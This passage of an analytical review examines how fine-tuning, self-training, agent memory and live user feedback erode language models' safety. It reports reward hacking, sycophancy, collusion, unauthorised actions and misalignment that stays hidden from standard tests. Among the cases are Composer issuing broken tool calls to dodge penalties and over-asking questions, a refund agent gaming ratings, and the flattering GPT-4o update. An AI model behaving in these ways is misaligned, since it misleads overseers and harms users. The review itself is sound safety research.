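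The basin is a useful picture, but it may exaggerate how suddenly safety fails in practice. A success rate of 12.7% indicates a partial loss of safety, so ordinary training evidently doesn't always make safety collapse all at once. Training also moves the weights in particular directions, and a model that stays safe under large random changes to its weights could still become unsafe after a small change in the direction its new training pushes them.

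### Which examples cause most of the drift

Some training examples contribute more than others to drift and attack success. For each example, Bach and colleagues calculated the gradient, which indicates how the weights should change to make that example's answer more probable. A longer gradient means a larger change. They trained copies of two models on different fifths of Dolly. The Qwen copy trained on the fifth with the longest gradients had a drift of 29.7 and an attack success rate of 18.4%, compared with 13.0 and 5.8% for the copy trained on the fifth closest to the median length. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

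The examples with large gradients were harmless. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group, and many were classification tasks or questions with a short factual answer. An aligned chat model tends to write a helpful paragraph, so training it to reply with a single word requires a large change. Many commercial tasks involve similar training, such as teaching a model to sort support tickets, which would use thousands of one-word answers.

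Training on these examples also moved the models' word probabilities closer to those of their pre-trained versions, before alignment. Bach and colleagues connect this to a theory of elasticity, in which a model tends to return towards its pre-trained state because it learned from much more text in pre-training than in alignment. Their direct evidence is modest. In the final layer, the correlation between the length of an example's gradient and how closely that gradient pointed back towards the pre-trained weights was between 0.18 and 0.41 in the clearest cases. The middle layers showed no such effect.

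A related result suggests that training on very few examples can make a model more vulnerable to attack. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on 100 harmless examples, selected because they affected the weights much as harmful ones would, raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 examples chosen at random.

Bach and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to continual learning, training three models on four datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They averaged the attack success rate over the four stages and compared several ways of protecting the models.

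| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for changing word probabilities (KL) | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for changing important weights (EWC) | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| A separate set of directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

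Selecting examples worked best, and the models learned their tasks about as well as, or better than, they did with ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the benefit probably came from training on less data, because random selection helped too. Choosing the examples with the shortest gradients protected safety even more but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Both penalties are anchors, but the first did almost nothing and the second barely helped Llama, so an anchor can evidently preserve the wrong things. Selection didn't preserve the original state either. Llama's average was 18.3% after only four datasets, far above the 3.2% it started with. The rates also varied widely between stages, and the method needs about 50% more computing.

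### Learning new preferences in sequence

In those experiments, the new data taught skills, and any change in safety was a side effect. Developers may also want to teach a deployed model new preferences without erasing earlier ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed *LifeAlign* for this purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of preferences in turn, covering instruction-following, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness.

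Their starting point is a standard method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. Let p be the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the better answer is better. The standard method minimises −ln p, and LifeAlign minimises

−(1 − p)² ln p

LifeAlign lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.17 for a pair the model is unsure about (p = 0.5), and from 0.105 to 0.001 for a pair it has learned well (p = 0.9). An uncertain pair therefore contributes about 160 times as much to the loss as a well-learned one, compared with 7 times in the standard method. This keeps training from repeatedly reinforcing preferences the model already has. LifeAlign also stores a fifth of each task's data and mixes it into later training.

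After each task, LifeAlign's second step edits the change in the weights before making it permanent. It first discards the weakest components of the change as noise. It then halves the part of the remainder that lies along directions used by earlier tasks, because that part could overwrite earlier preferences, and leaves the rest unaltered.

Li and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek, grade the answers. The table gives the average final score on all six tasks and the average change in score on earlier tasks from when the model first learned them to the end of training.

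| Method | Change on earlier tasks | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Replay of stored examples (ER) | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| Penalty for changing important weights (EWC) | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| A separate set of directions for each task (O-LoRA) | −18.3 | 48.7 |
| Learned prompts (L2P) | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six tasks at once | – | 57.0 |

LifeAlign improved slightly on the earlier tasks and ended up performing as well as a model trained on all six tasks together. L2P forgot even less, but only because it learned so little. O-LoRA had a higher average score over the course of training, then lost much of it. The editing step accounted for most of LifeAlign's reduction in forgetting. With neither the editing step nor the new loss, scores on earlier tasks fell by 7.0. The new loss alone reduced the drop to 4.5, and the editing step alone reduced it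 to almost zero. Reversing the order of the tasks made little difference to LifeAlign's results.

This is good evidence that learning new preferences need not erase old ones, at least over six tasks. It is weaker evidence about bad feedback, because the researchers wanted the model to learn everything in the data. If customers rewarded flattery, LifeAlign would presumably teach the model to flatter and then protect that behavior from later correction. In the simple drift equation, the method strengthens the anchor λ and leaves the bias b unchanged.

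### When safety held up

Some experiments found that further training did little or no damage. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets that had caused emergent misalignment in earlier work. They tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and the behaviour of these models hardly changed.

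That result contrasts with Bach and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning, which did considerable damage with harmless data. One likely reason is that the controls learned from answers that were themselves examples of good conduct. Another is that Domingues and colleagues used a learning rate, the setting that scales each training step, one tenth as large as the one Bach and colleagues used for their four datasets. The studies also used different models and tests, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

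Lowering the learning rate clearly helped within a single model. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate, it learned the task almost as well and showed 76.5% less misalignment. They also found that open models usually mastered the task before becoming misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

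Two other studies give less reason for optimism. Betley and colleagues found that one model's skill at the task kept improving after misalignment had begun, and doubted that early stopping would be a simple solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found that among runs that fit the training data equally well, none was clearly better aligned. These results may be compatible with the more optimistic ones, because a model can score almost perfectly on a task long before it stops fitting the fine details of the examples, and most of the damage may happen in that later part of training.

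Stopping training early failed when the data was closer to the values being tested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned so early that stopping beforehand would have left each with less than 90% of the new skill. With insecure code, only two of 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs. The data also seems to matter more than the model within the Llama family. A Llama model with 70 billion weights became significantly misaligned in only one of two runs on insecure code, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised a similar model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

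Larger models were not safer. On insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in bigger models, with a correlation of 0.67, and consistent misalignment only above 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, so the two findings don't conflict. They measured each shift as a share of the room left for a behaviour to get worse:

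shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two most recently released models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least on average, but Gemma's shift for deception alone was 0.425. A shift of that size would raise a deception rate of 50% to 71%. Qwen may have changed so little because its unusual design limited the effect of the training. In 48 of its 64 layers, the adapters did not reach the part that combines information from different words.

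A model can also pass a standard test and still be unsafe. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found, according to Domingues and colleagues, that some common remedies hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. The treated models behave well on the usual questions but badly when something in the context triggers the old behaviour.

### From a few rounds to months of learning

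A loop like Cursor's could produce well over a thousand checkpoints a year, while the experiments above cover between one and six datasets. We can't tell from one round of training whether damage accumulates. After a single pass through Alpaca, Llama-2 avoided the worst grade on 84% of harmful requests. That result is consistent with every further round having the same proportional effect, which would lower the figure to 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%, after ten rounds. It is also consistent with the first round doing all the damage that such data can do, in which case the figure would stay at 84%.

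In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models on repeated cycles of misaligned and aligned data. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but both the damage and the recovery depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly repairs a misaligned model. Most of that rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that occasional training on good examples will undo the effects of the previous month's work.

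In some respects the experiments are harsher than normal use. Researchers often chose data because it was bad, trained on it without anything to keep the model close to its original behavior, and continued even if the model's values got worse. A careful company would mix in values training and test checkpoints before releasing them. In other respects the experiments are too gentle. The researchers fixed the training data in advance, so a model's drift could not change the feedback it learned from next. Most of the models also learned by imitating written answers, whereas a system like Cursor's learns from how people react to its own work. Experiments on agents that train on their own output are closer to how such a system learns.

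Schreiber and Goldstein's remedy, stopping training early, is particularly hard to apply to continual learning. It works because the developer can end training once the model has learned the task. A model that learns continually keeps training on the same kind of work long after mastering it, and most of the misalignment from insecure code appeared at that stage.

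## Experiments on agents that learn from their own work

A model can also learn from exercises it sets itself, or from how people respond to its work, so its values could change without anyone choosing bad data for it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four ways an agent can change itself in *Your Agent May Misevolve*: updating its weights, adding to its memory, building tools, and rearranging the steps it follows. They gave several of their systems the same safety tests before and after the change.

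### Models that write their own exercises

Absolute Zero is a training method in which one model writes small programming puzzles and then solves them. Software runs the code to check the answers, and training rewards the model for correct solutions and for puzzles it can learn from. None of the puzzles or solutions are openly harmful.

Shao and colleagues gave all three sets of harmful requests to four published Absolute Zero models and to the models they were trained from. The table shows the share of safe answers before and after self-training.

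| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% |

All twelve scores fell. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a drop of 4.5 points is 18 answers and could be due to chance. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, and its drops are far too large to be due to chance.

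To track the decline, the researchers ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two smaller models for 200 training steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually over the whole run. This is some of the best evidence that damage from a model's own learning can accumulate, though 200 steps is short compared with months of deployment.

The main weakness is that Absolute Zero starts from base models, which are pre-trained but not aligned, so they had little safe behavior to lose. The two coder models refused only about a third of requests to write malware before self-training, and 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards. A base model may also give a rambling answer to a harmful request, which a grader could count as safe. Some of the measured decline in safety may therefore come from models getting better at answering questions of any kind. That explanation fits the malware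 test less well, because only clear refusals counted there.

Shao and colleagues also tested two systems built on models with further training. One began with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an aligned chat model, and trained it on planning tasks in invented environments. It too became less safe. The other, SEAgent, operates a computer and practises on tasks that get harder as it improves. After this practice, the share of 140 risky situations in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. When a user asked for a horrific picture to be inserted into an ordinary video to scare people, the original agent refused and the self-trained one began the task. Unsafe actions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The figures for any one category are rough because the 140 situations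 were spread over ten categories.

The smallest Absolute Zero model's HarmBench score fell from 64.0% to 59.5% after self-training, and a short round of safety training then raised it to 62.75%.

### Learning from a user's replies

Most office work, unlike a programming puzzle, has no right answer that software can check, so an agent that learns on the job has to rely partly on how people react. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers.

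After each answer from the agent, a second model reads the user's next message and scores the answer as 1 (good), −1 (bad) or 0 (unclear). If the user has corrected the agent, for example by pointing out that it should have checked a file first, the second model also turns the correction into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how probable each word of the agent's answer would have been with it. Training adjusts the weights to bring the agent's probabilities without the hint closer to these, so that next time it behaves more as if it had already received the hint. The system updates the weights after every 16 samples while the agent keeps working.

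Wang and colleagues tested it with three users, all played by a language model, who worked on school mathematics. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done". The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent satisfied a user with its first answer three times in a row.

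This took about 10 sessions on average when all three users shared one model, and 15 when each user had a separate model. Two systems that learned through external memory also took about 15. Changing a model's weights can therefore change its habits within 10 to 15 sessions, at least in a small model with 4 billion weights.

These habits were matters of style, and Wang and colleagues reported no test of refusals or honesty. The student comes closest to raising a question of values, because he wants to hide his use of AI. But the published instructions for the simulated student describe someone who wants to understand the method, and they forbid him to ask the agent to hide its help. The experiment can't show whether an agent that learns to disguise homework becomes more willing to deceive people in other ways.

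The scoring rules are a better reason for concern. The second model scores the agent on whether it fulfilled the user's intent, and counts a rephrased request as a sign of failure. Suppose someone asks for help with a scam, the agent refuses, and the person asks again in different words. The refusal would score −1, and the next update would make refusing a little less likely. The rules make no exception for requests that the agent should refuse. In the earlier equation for drift, users like this one make the bias b positive.

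The teacher's preferences carry a milder version of the same risk. Before training, the agent's comment on one piece of homework gave only the correct answer, 189 hours. After training, it wrote five short paragraphs of praise with emoji. The teacher's criterion was warmth, which an agent could meet by praising work that contains mistakes, though friendly comments can also be accurate.

### A coding agent that saved its strategies

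To study external memory, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent called SE-Agent work on 50 software problems for three rounds and save strategies from its past attempts. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model with thorough safety training. They then gave the model 160 requests to write malware, both with and without the saved strategies.

Without the memory, the model refused all but one of the requests (99.4%). With it, the model refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the model neither clearly refused nor fulfilled the request. It may, for instance, have written irrelevant or incomplete code.

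Unlike the Absolute Zero models, this one was well aligned to begin with, and the strategies came from ordinary software repairs. But the two tests differed in more than the memory. The first prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant, while the second also included an instruction to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. That instruction could encourage a model to go ahead with the task even if the notes below it were useless. A fairer comparison would have kept the instruction and replaced the notes with irrelevant text.

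The researchers tried to remedy the problem by describing the memories as reference material and telling the agent to make its own decision. Refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%, which suggests that the wording matters. Refusals did not return to their original rate, so the notes themselves may well have had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

### Copying whatever worked before

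Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents repeat actions that earned good results in the past, even when those actions no longer help anyone. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

On average, the seven models tested followed the record against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Without memory, no model did so in any case. Describing the memories as reference material lowered the average to 51.4%.

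The comparison with no memory shows that the record caused the bad decisions. However, the researchers wrote the record themselves, so the cases show how models use misleading experience but not how often an agent's own work would produce it. In the customer service cases, the instructions also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so an agent that gives an undeserved refund is doing roughly what its operator asked for.

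In a simulation, the misleading experience built up by itself. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played a customer service agent and another played its customers. After each conversation, the simulated customer rated the agent, and the rating went into the agent's memory. The simulation ran for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave the agent 10 test requests every 10 rounds. Its rate of safe behavior held steady until round 60, when it collapsed. The likely cause, recorded in the logs, was an unreasonable refund that the agent had granted between rounds 50 and 60. The agent received a high rating for it and from then on treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

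This is a vivid example of alignment tipping, but ten requests are too few to tell confidently when the agent changed. An agent that mishandled 10% of requests would still pass all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a gradual decline could easily look like a stable period followed by a collapse. Shao and colleagues also describe only one run. Their published rating instructions add to the uncertainty, because they describe a customer who wants to buy a drone and gives a high score only if the salesman lies about it. If the ratings in the refund simulation were as perverse, the agent had little chance of learning anything good.

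### Easy problems and hard ones

The refund agent let down its employer, but agents in another experiment learned a habit that mainly hurt their own results. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had agents solve mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, for a deduction of 0.2 points, or by writing and running code, for a deduction of 0.7. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points. When both methods gave the right answer, agents therefore scored higher by skipping the code, netting 1.0 points instead of 0.5.

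A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 points. Writing code deducted 0.5 points more than reasoning alone, so it was worth using on these problems whenever it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. An agent with good judgment would learn to skip code on easy problems and still write it for hard ones.

The main model was Qwen3-4B. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train one copy to use code, and trained another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. The weights were then fixed for the test, during which each agent saw only a growing record of its own attempts and rewards. The table compares results on 157 hard problems without any easy problems first and after five rounds of them.

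| Model | Used code on hard problems | Solved hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

Every model ended up using code less often, and the two specially trained to use it lost the most accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini fell to 19.7% after two rounds and then partly recovered. The untrained Qwen model used code more often after the first round before cutting back. Its accuracy fell by 4.5 points, which could be chance with only 157 problems.

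Giving up code also doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. After one easy problem, the DPO-trained model used code almost exactly as often as before, yet its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 52.9%. A longer prompt may distract a small model regardless of the prompt's content, and the experiment had no comparison with an equally long but irrelevant history. The stated rewards also complicate the results. A sample prompt that Han and colleagues published offers 1.2 points for a correct answer to a hard problem. With that reward, code is worth using only if it raises the chance of success by about 42 percentage points, so skipping it would often be the right choice.

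The result concerns judgment more than values, though Han and colleagues describe it as a loss of alignment. An agent that attempts an olympiad problem without running any code doesn't deceive or harm anyone. It has picked a method that suited the last five cases but doesn't suit this one, much like the chess players who missed a better solution because they saw a familiar one (the Einstellung effect). The experiment is fairly good evidence that an agent with a memory can become rigid within a few tasks. A more varied record may be enough to prevent this, since these agents saw only easy problems before the hard one.

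### Agents that watch one another

Han and colleagues then tested whether a habit can spread through a group. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B, some of which had been trained not to collude, each decided whether to do so. If enough of them colluded, everyone's money grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. The game ran for three rounds, and after each one all the agents saw one another's choices and the result.

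When collusion needed only four agents to succeed, the untrained agents colluded 76.8% of the time at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. The trained agents colluded more in later rounds. In one game between GRPO-trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion dropped, often almost to zero. The number of colluders required affected the collusion rate much more than the size of the reward did.

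The results fit the idea of a tipping point, where a group can move towards either extreme depending on how its first attempts turn out. They also show that a few rounds of experience can override a trained preference. But they are weak evidence of moral decline. In the sample prompt, the agents choose whether to "invest" in a shared pool or "keep money". Most people would call investing cooperation, and the agents' success harms nobody outside the group.

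A bargaining game gave a more reassuring result. Eight agents negotiated over a number such as a city's night-time noise limit, with some playing bar owners who wanted it higher and others playing residents who wanted it lower. An agent broke its role if it didn't propose moving the number in the direction its side wanted. Over six rounds, the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini broke their roles more and more often, while a DPO-trained model rarely did in any round. The effect of training lasted in this game, although training had failed to keep agents using code for hard problems. The other models may not have been misbehaving, since a resident who accepts the current noise limit may be compromising.

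### Notes that lose their source

An agent can also make mistakes when its memory records a claim without recording who made it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of a note that a user lives in Seattle. The agent may update the user's profile if the user said so, but should ask first if the claim came from someone else. If the note contains only the claim, the agent can't tell from it which case applies.

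The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations that differed in whether the user had personally stated the important fact, and ran them through seven ways of writing memories, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source deserved. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the error occurred in 17.8% of cases. In another 74.0%, the system saved no note of the claim, so about two-thirds of the claims it did save lost their source.

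Zhan and colleagues then gave agents notes with no source and a task that depended on them. The agents took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorised it and 49.4% of cases where the user had, so they could not tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the text of the note reduced the error only to 40.5%. Attaching an explicit label for the level of authority worked much better. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, labels assigned by a model cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

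This is a failure of judgment caused by poor records, not a loss of concern for users' permission. The agents had no way of knowing that permission was missing. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) supports this reading with a direct test. When an agent's notes contained a false permission, it took an unauthorised action in 99.0% of trials. When accurate notes replaced them and nothing else changed, it did so in one of 390 trials. Notes were also more likely to contain a false permission when later text repeated a permission that had since been withdrawn. The rate was 0.5% with no repetitions and 17.5% with two.

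A habit may spread through memory less readily than a false permission does. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had an agent write several answers to each question and saved the ones a biased evaluator preferred. Other agents then worked with those answers in their memory. A preference for longer answers spread with an older DeepSeek model, but not with a newer one or with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The abstract gives a high figure for this second bias, but it comes from a single run that Liu could not replicate.

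The study is small, with six test questions in the comparison between models and only one run with Claude. It may also have found no effect for authorities simply because, in some of those runs, the evaluator gave all the candidate answers similar scores, which left almost no bias to pass on. Still, the results give reason not to assume that whatever gets into a memory will shape every agent that reads it.

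Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that an agent can leave notes that lead a later, ordinary agent to act on an outright harmful goal. However, they had deliberately made the first agent misaligned through its instructions.

### Tools and procedures

Agents can also save and reuse programs they have written. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a file designed to overwrite part of the operating system. The models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In slightly more than half of these failures, the saved program was flawed. In the rest, the program was sound, but the agent left out a check that the new situation required.

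One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone might use to identify a patient. This is a practical example of rigidity, since the agent reused a tool that was fine for its original job but not for the new one.

The study did not measure how the same models would have handled the risky tasks without a saved tool, so some of these failures may be carelessness unrelated to learning. The same limitation applies to a test in which six models packaged software projects from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.28% of the projects, but it refused 69.0% when the researchers told it to check for safety first.

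In the last of the four routes, an agent can become less safe without any change to its model or memory. An automatic method called AFlow rearranged the steps an agent followed to write code, and kept the arrangement that performed best on ordinary programming problems. In that arrangement, the model wrote three solutions and then picked one. The agent's refusal rate on requests for malware fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

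Simple probability may explain much of this drop. If the final step selects any working program over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of refusal, that happens 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%. But attempts at the same request are probably similar, which would make three refusals more likely than 4.8%, so other parts of the new procedure may also have lowered the rate. When the researchers told the agent to consider safety as it picked a solution, the refusal rate rose to only 13.1%.

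### Gradual decline and sudden change

Shao and colleagues conclude that agents decline gradually when they learn through their weights and can change suddenly when they learn through memory. A plausible reason is that a single unusual result can have a larger effect on an agent that learns through memory. The refund agent's prompt listed how often each action had succeeded. Suppose explaining the company's policy had satisfied 45 of 50 customers, and the agent had given one refund, to a customer who was delighted. The list would show a 90% success rate for explanations and 100% for refunds. An agent that trusts the list would switch to refunds after that one customer, and later customers would be unlikely to complain about getting their money back. A training step usually combines many examples and changes the weights only slightly, so one odd refund would have little effect.

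The evidence for this contrast is much weaker than the reasoning. The two experiments used different models and different tests, with 400 requests at each check in one and 10 in the other. The researchers also drew a smoothed curve through the self-training results, which would hide a small sudden drop. Other experiments make the contrast less clear still. Han and colleagues' agents learned only from the record in their prompts, yet most of them gave up code over several rounds. Conversely, Bach and colleagues' safety basin implies that gradual changes to the weights can cause a sudden loss of safety. The speed of a change probably depends at least as much on the feedback as on where the agent stores what it has learned.

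The two routes differ more reliably in how far a change reaches. A bad note affects only the agents that read it, on tasks where the memory system retrieves it, while a change in the weights affects everyone who uses the model. When Wang and colleagues' three users shared one model, the student's complaints about numbered lists adjusted the same weights that generated the teacher's comments. People can also read a note and delete it, although clearing a memory raises other questions. Nobody can look through a model's weights to find what it learned from one customer.

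## What has been observed in systems learning from live users

In most experiments on agents that learn from feedback, the feedback came from researchers or from language models playing customers. Real customers are harder to predict. Only companies with live products can study how a model changes as it learns from real customers, and these companies have published little. The most detailed accounts are Cursor's, of its coding model Composer, and OpenAI's, of a ChatGPT update it withdrew within days.

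### Cursor's five-hour loop

Developers usually train coding models in simulations, which can imitate a programmer's computer closely but the programmer much less well. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues also trained Composer on real user sessions, as they described in March 2026. They had already used the method on Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model.

Each cycle starts with the checkpoint that customers are using. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from their sessions and converts the customers' responses into rewards, then adjusts all the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. It then runs the new checkpoint through several tests, including CursorBench, a set of programming tasks from its own engineers' work. If no score has dropped significantly, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it. The cycle takes about five hours.

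Updating quickly keeps Cursor's training data current. If Cursor trained today's model on reactions to last month's, it might be correcting habits the model no longer has. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old reactions could also push a behaviour past the point where more of it helps. Each update still needs a large batch of sessions, because one customer's reaction is weak evidence of quality. A programmer might delete good code because the plan changed.

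Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, giving some users the updated Composer 1.5 while others kept the old version. With the update, the rate at which edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response delays by 10.3%. The first two gains are modest. If 70% of edits had survived before, for example, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to 71.6%. Jackson and colleagues don't give baselines or say how long the test ran.

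The test is good evidence that the updates changed how people responded to Composer. It is weaker evidence that the model became more useful, because a model can improve some of these figures by doing less. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and the rest are hard, and 90% of edits survive on the easy requests but only 50% on the hard ones. A model that attempts every request makes 74 lasting edits, a survival rate of 74%. If it stops attempting the hard ones, the rate rises to 90%, but users get only 54 lasting edits. Composer learned to do something similar at one point.

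### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, short instructions that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Some invented numbers show why a broken call scored better than a genuine attempt at a hard task. Suppose a success scores 1 point and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, while a broken call, which was discarded, scores 0. The model couldn't have learned anything directly from the discarded examples, but each failure that did count made genuine attempts at such tasks a little less probable, which presumably left broken calls relatively more probable. Cursor fixed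 the problem by counting broken calls as failures, so in this example a broken call would score −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for a genuine attempt.

Composer also learned to ask too many clarifying questions. This problem was subtler because Cursor wanted the model to ask when a request was ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalise every question. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write, so asking a question was safer than making a risky edit. The reward never penalised asking, however rarely the model edited anything, so the habit could keep growing. Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised.

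Habits like these can also appear without live users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how, during training on simulated tasks, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team occasionally added new rewards to correct such behaviour. But live training gives a model more to exploit, because any flaw in how the company collects data or converts it into rewards can become a way to score well.

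Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a programmer who needs working code will object, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly, since Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A programmer can see at once that a file hasn't changed, but she might not notice a security flaw for months. Until then, her acceptance of the code would count in the model's favour.

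As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That would make it harder for a model to benefit from avoiding difficult work. This feedback wouldn't help much with flaws that users also miss in the finished result.

### Usefulness without a test of values

Composer protected its score by asking unnecessary questions, which served the user poorly. This looks like self-interest, but it may have been only a narrow coding habit. Other researchers have found that training a model on harmless examples of reward hacking can make it misbehave more broadly, so it would have been useful to test the affected checkpoints for honesty and refusals.

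Jackson and colleagues report no test of Composer's values. The main text of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists tests of code quality, how the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, whether it follows instructions, and whether it leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. Some of these measure judgment, but none measures honesty or refusals. There is therefore no public evidence either way about whether live training changed Composer's values.

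Cursor also changes its tests as its users' work changes. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench in March 2026 but 52.2% on a later version with harder tasks. Harder tasks are a sensible way to compare new models, but Cursor would also have to keep running the old version to find out whether a single model had drifted. Some behaviour is also difficult to test. When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor wrote that communication style matters to users but existing benchmarks don't capture it well.

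### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 provides clearer evidence that user feedback can change a model's values. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this could endanger people's mental health.

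OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

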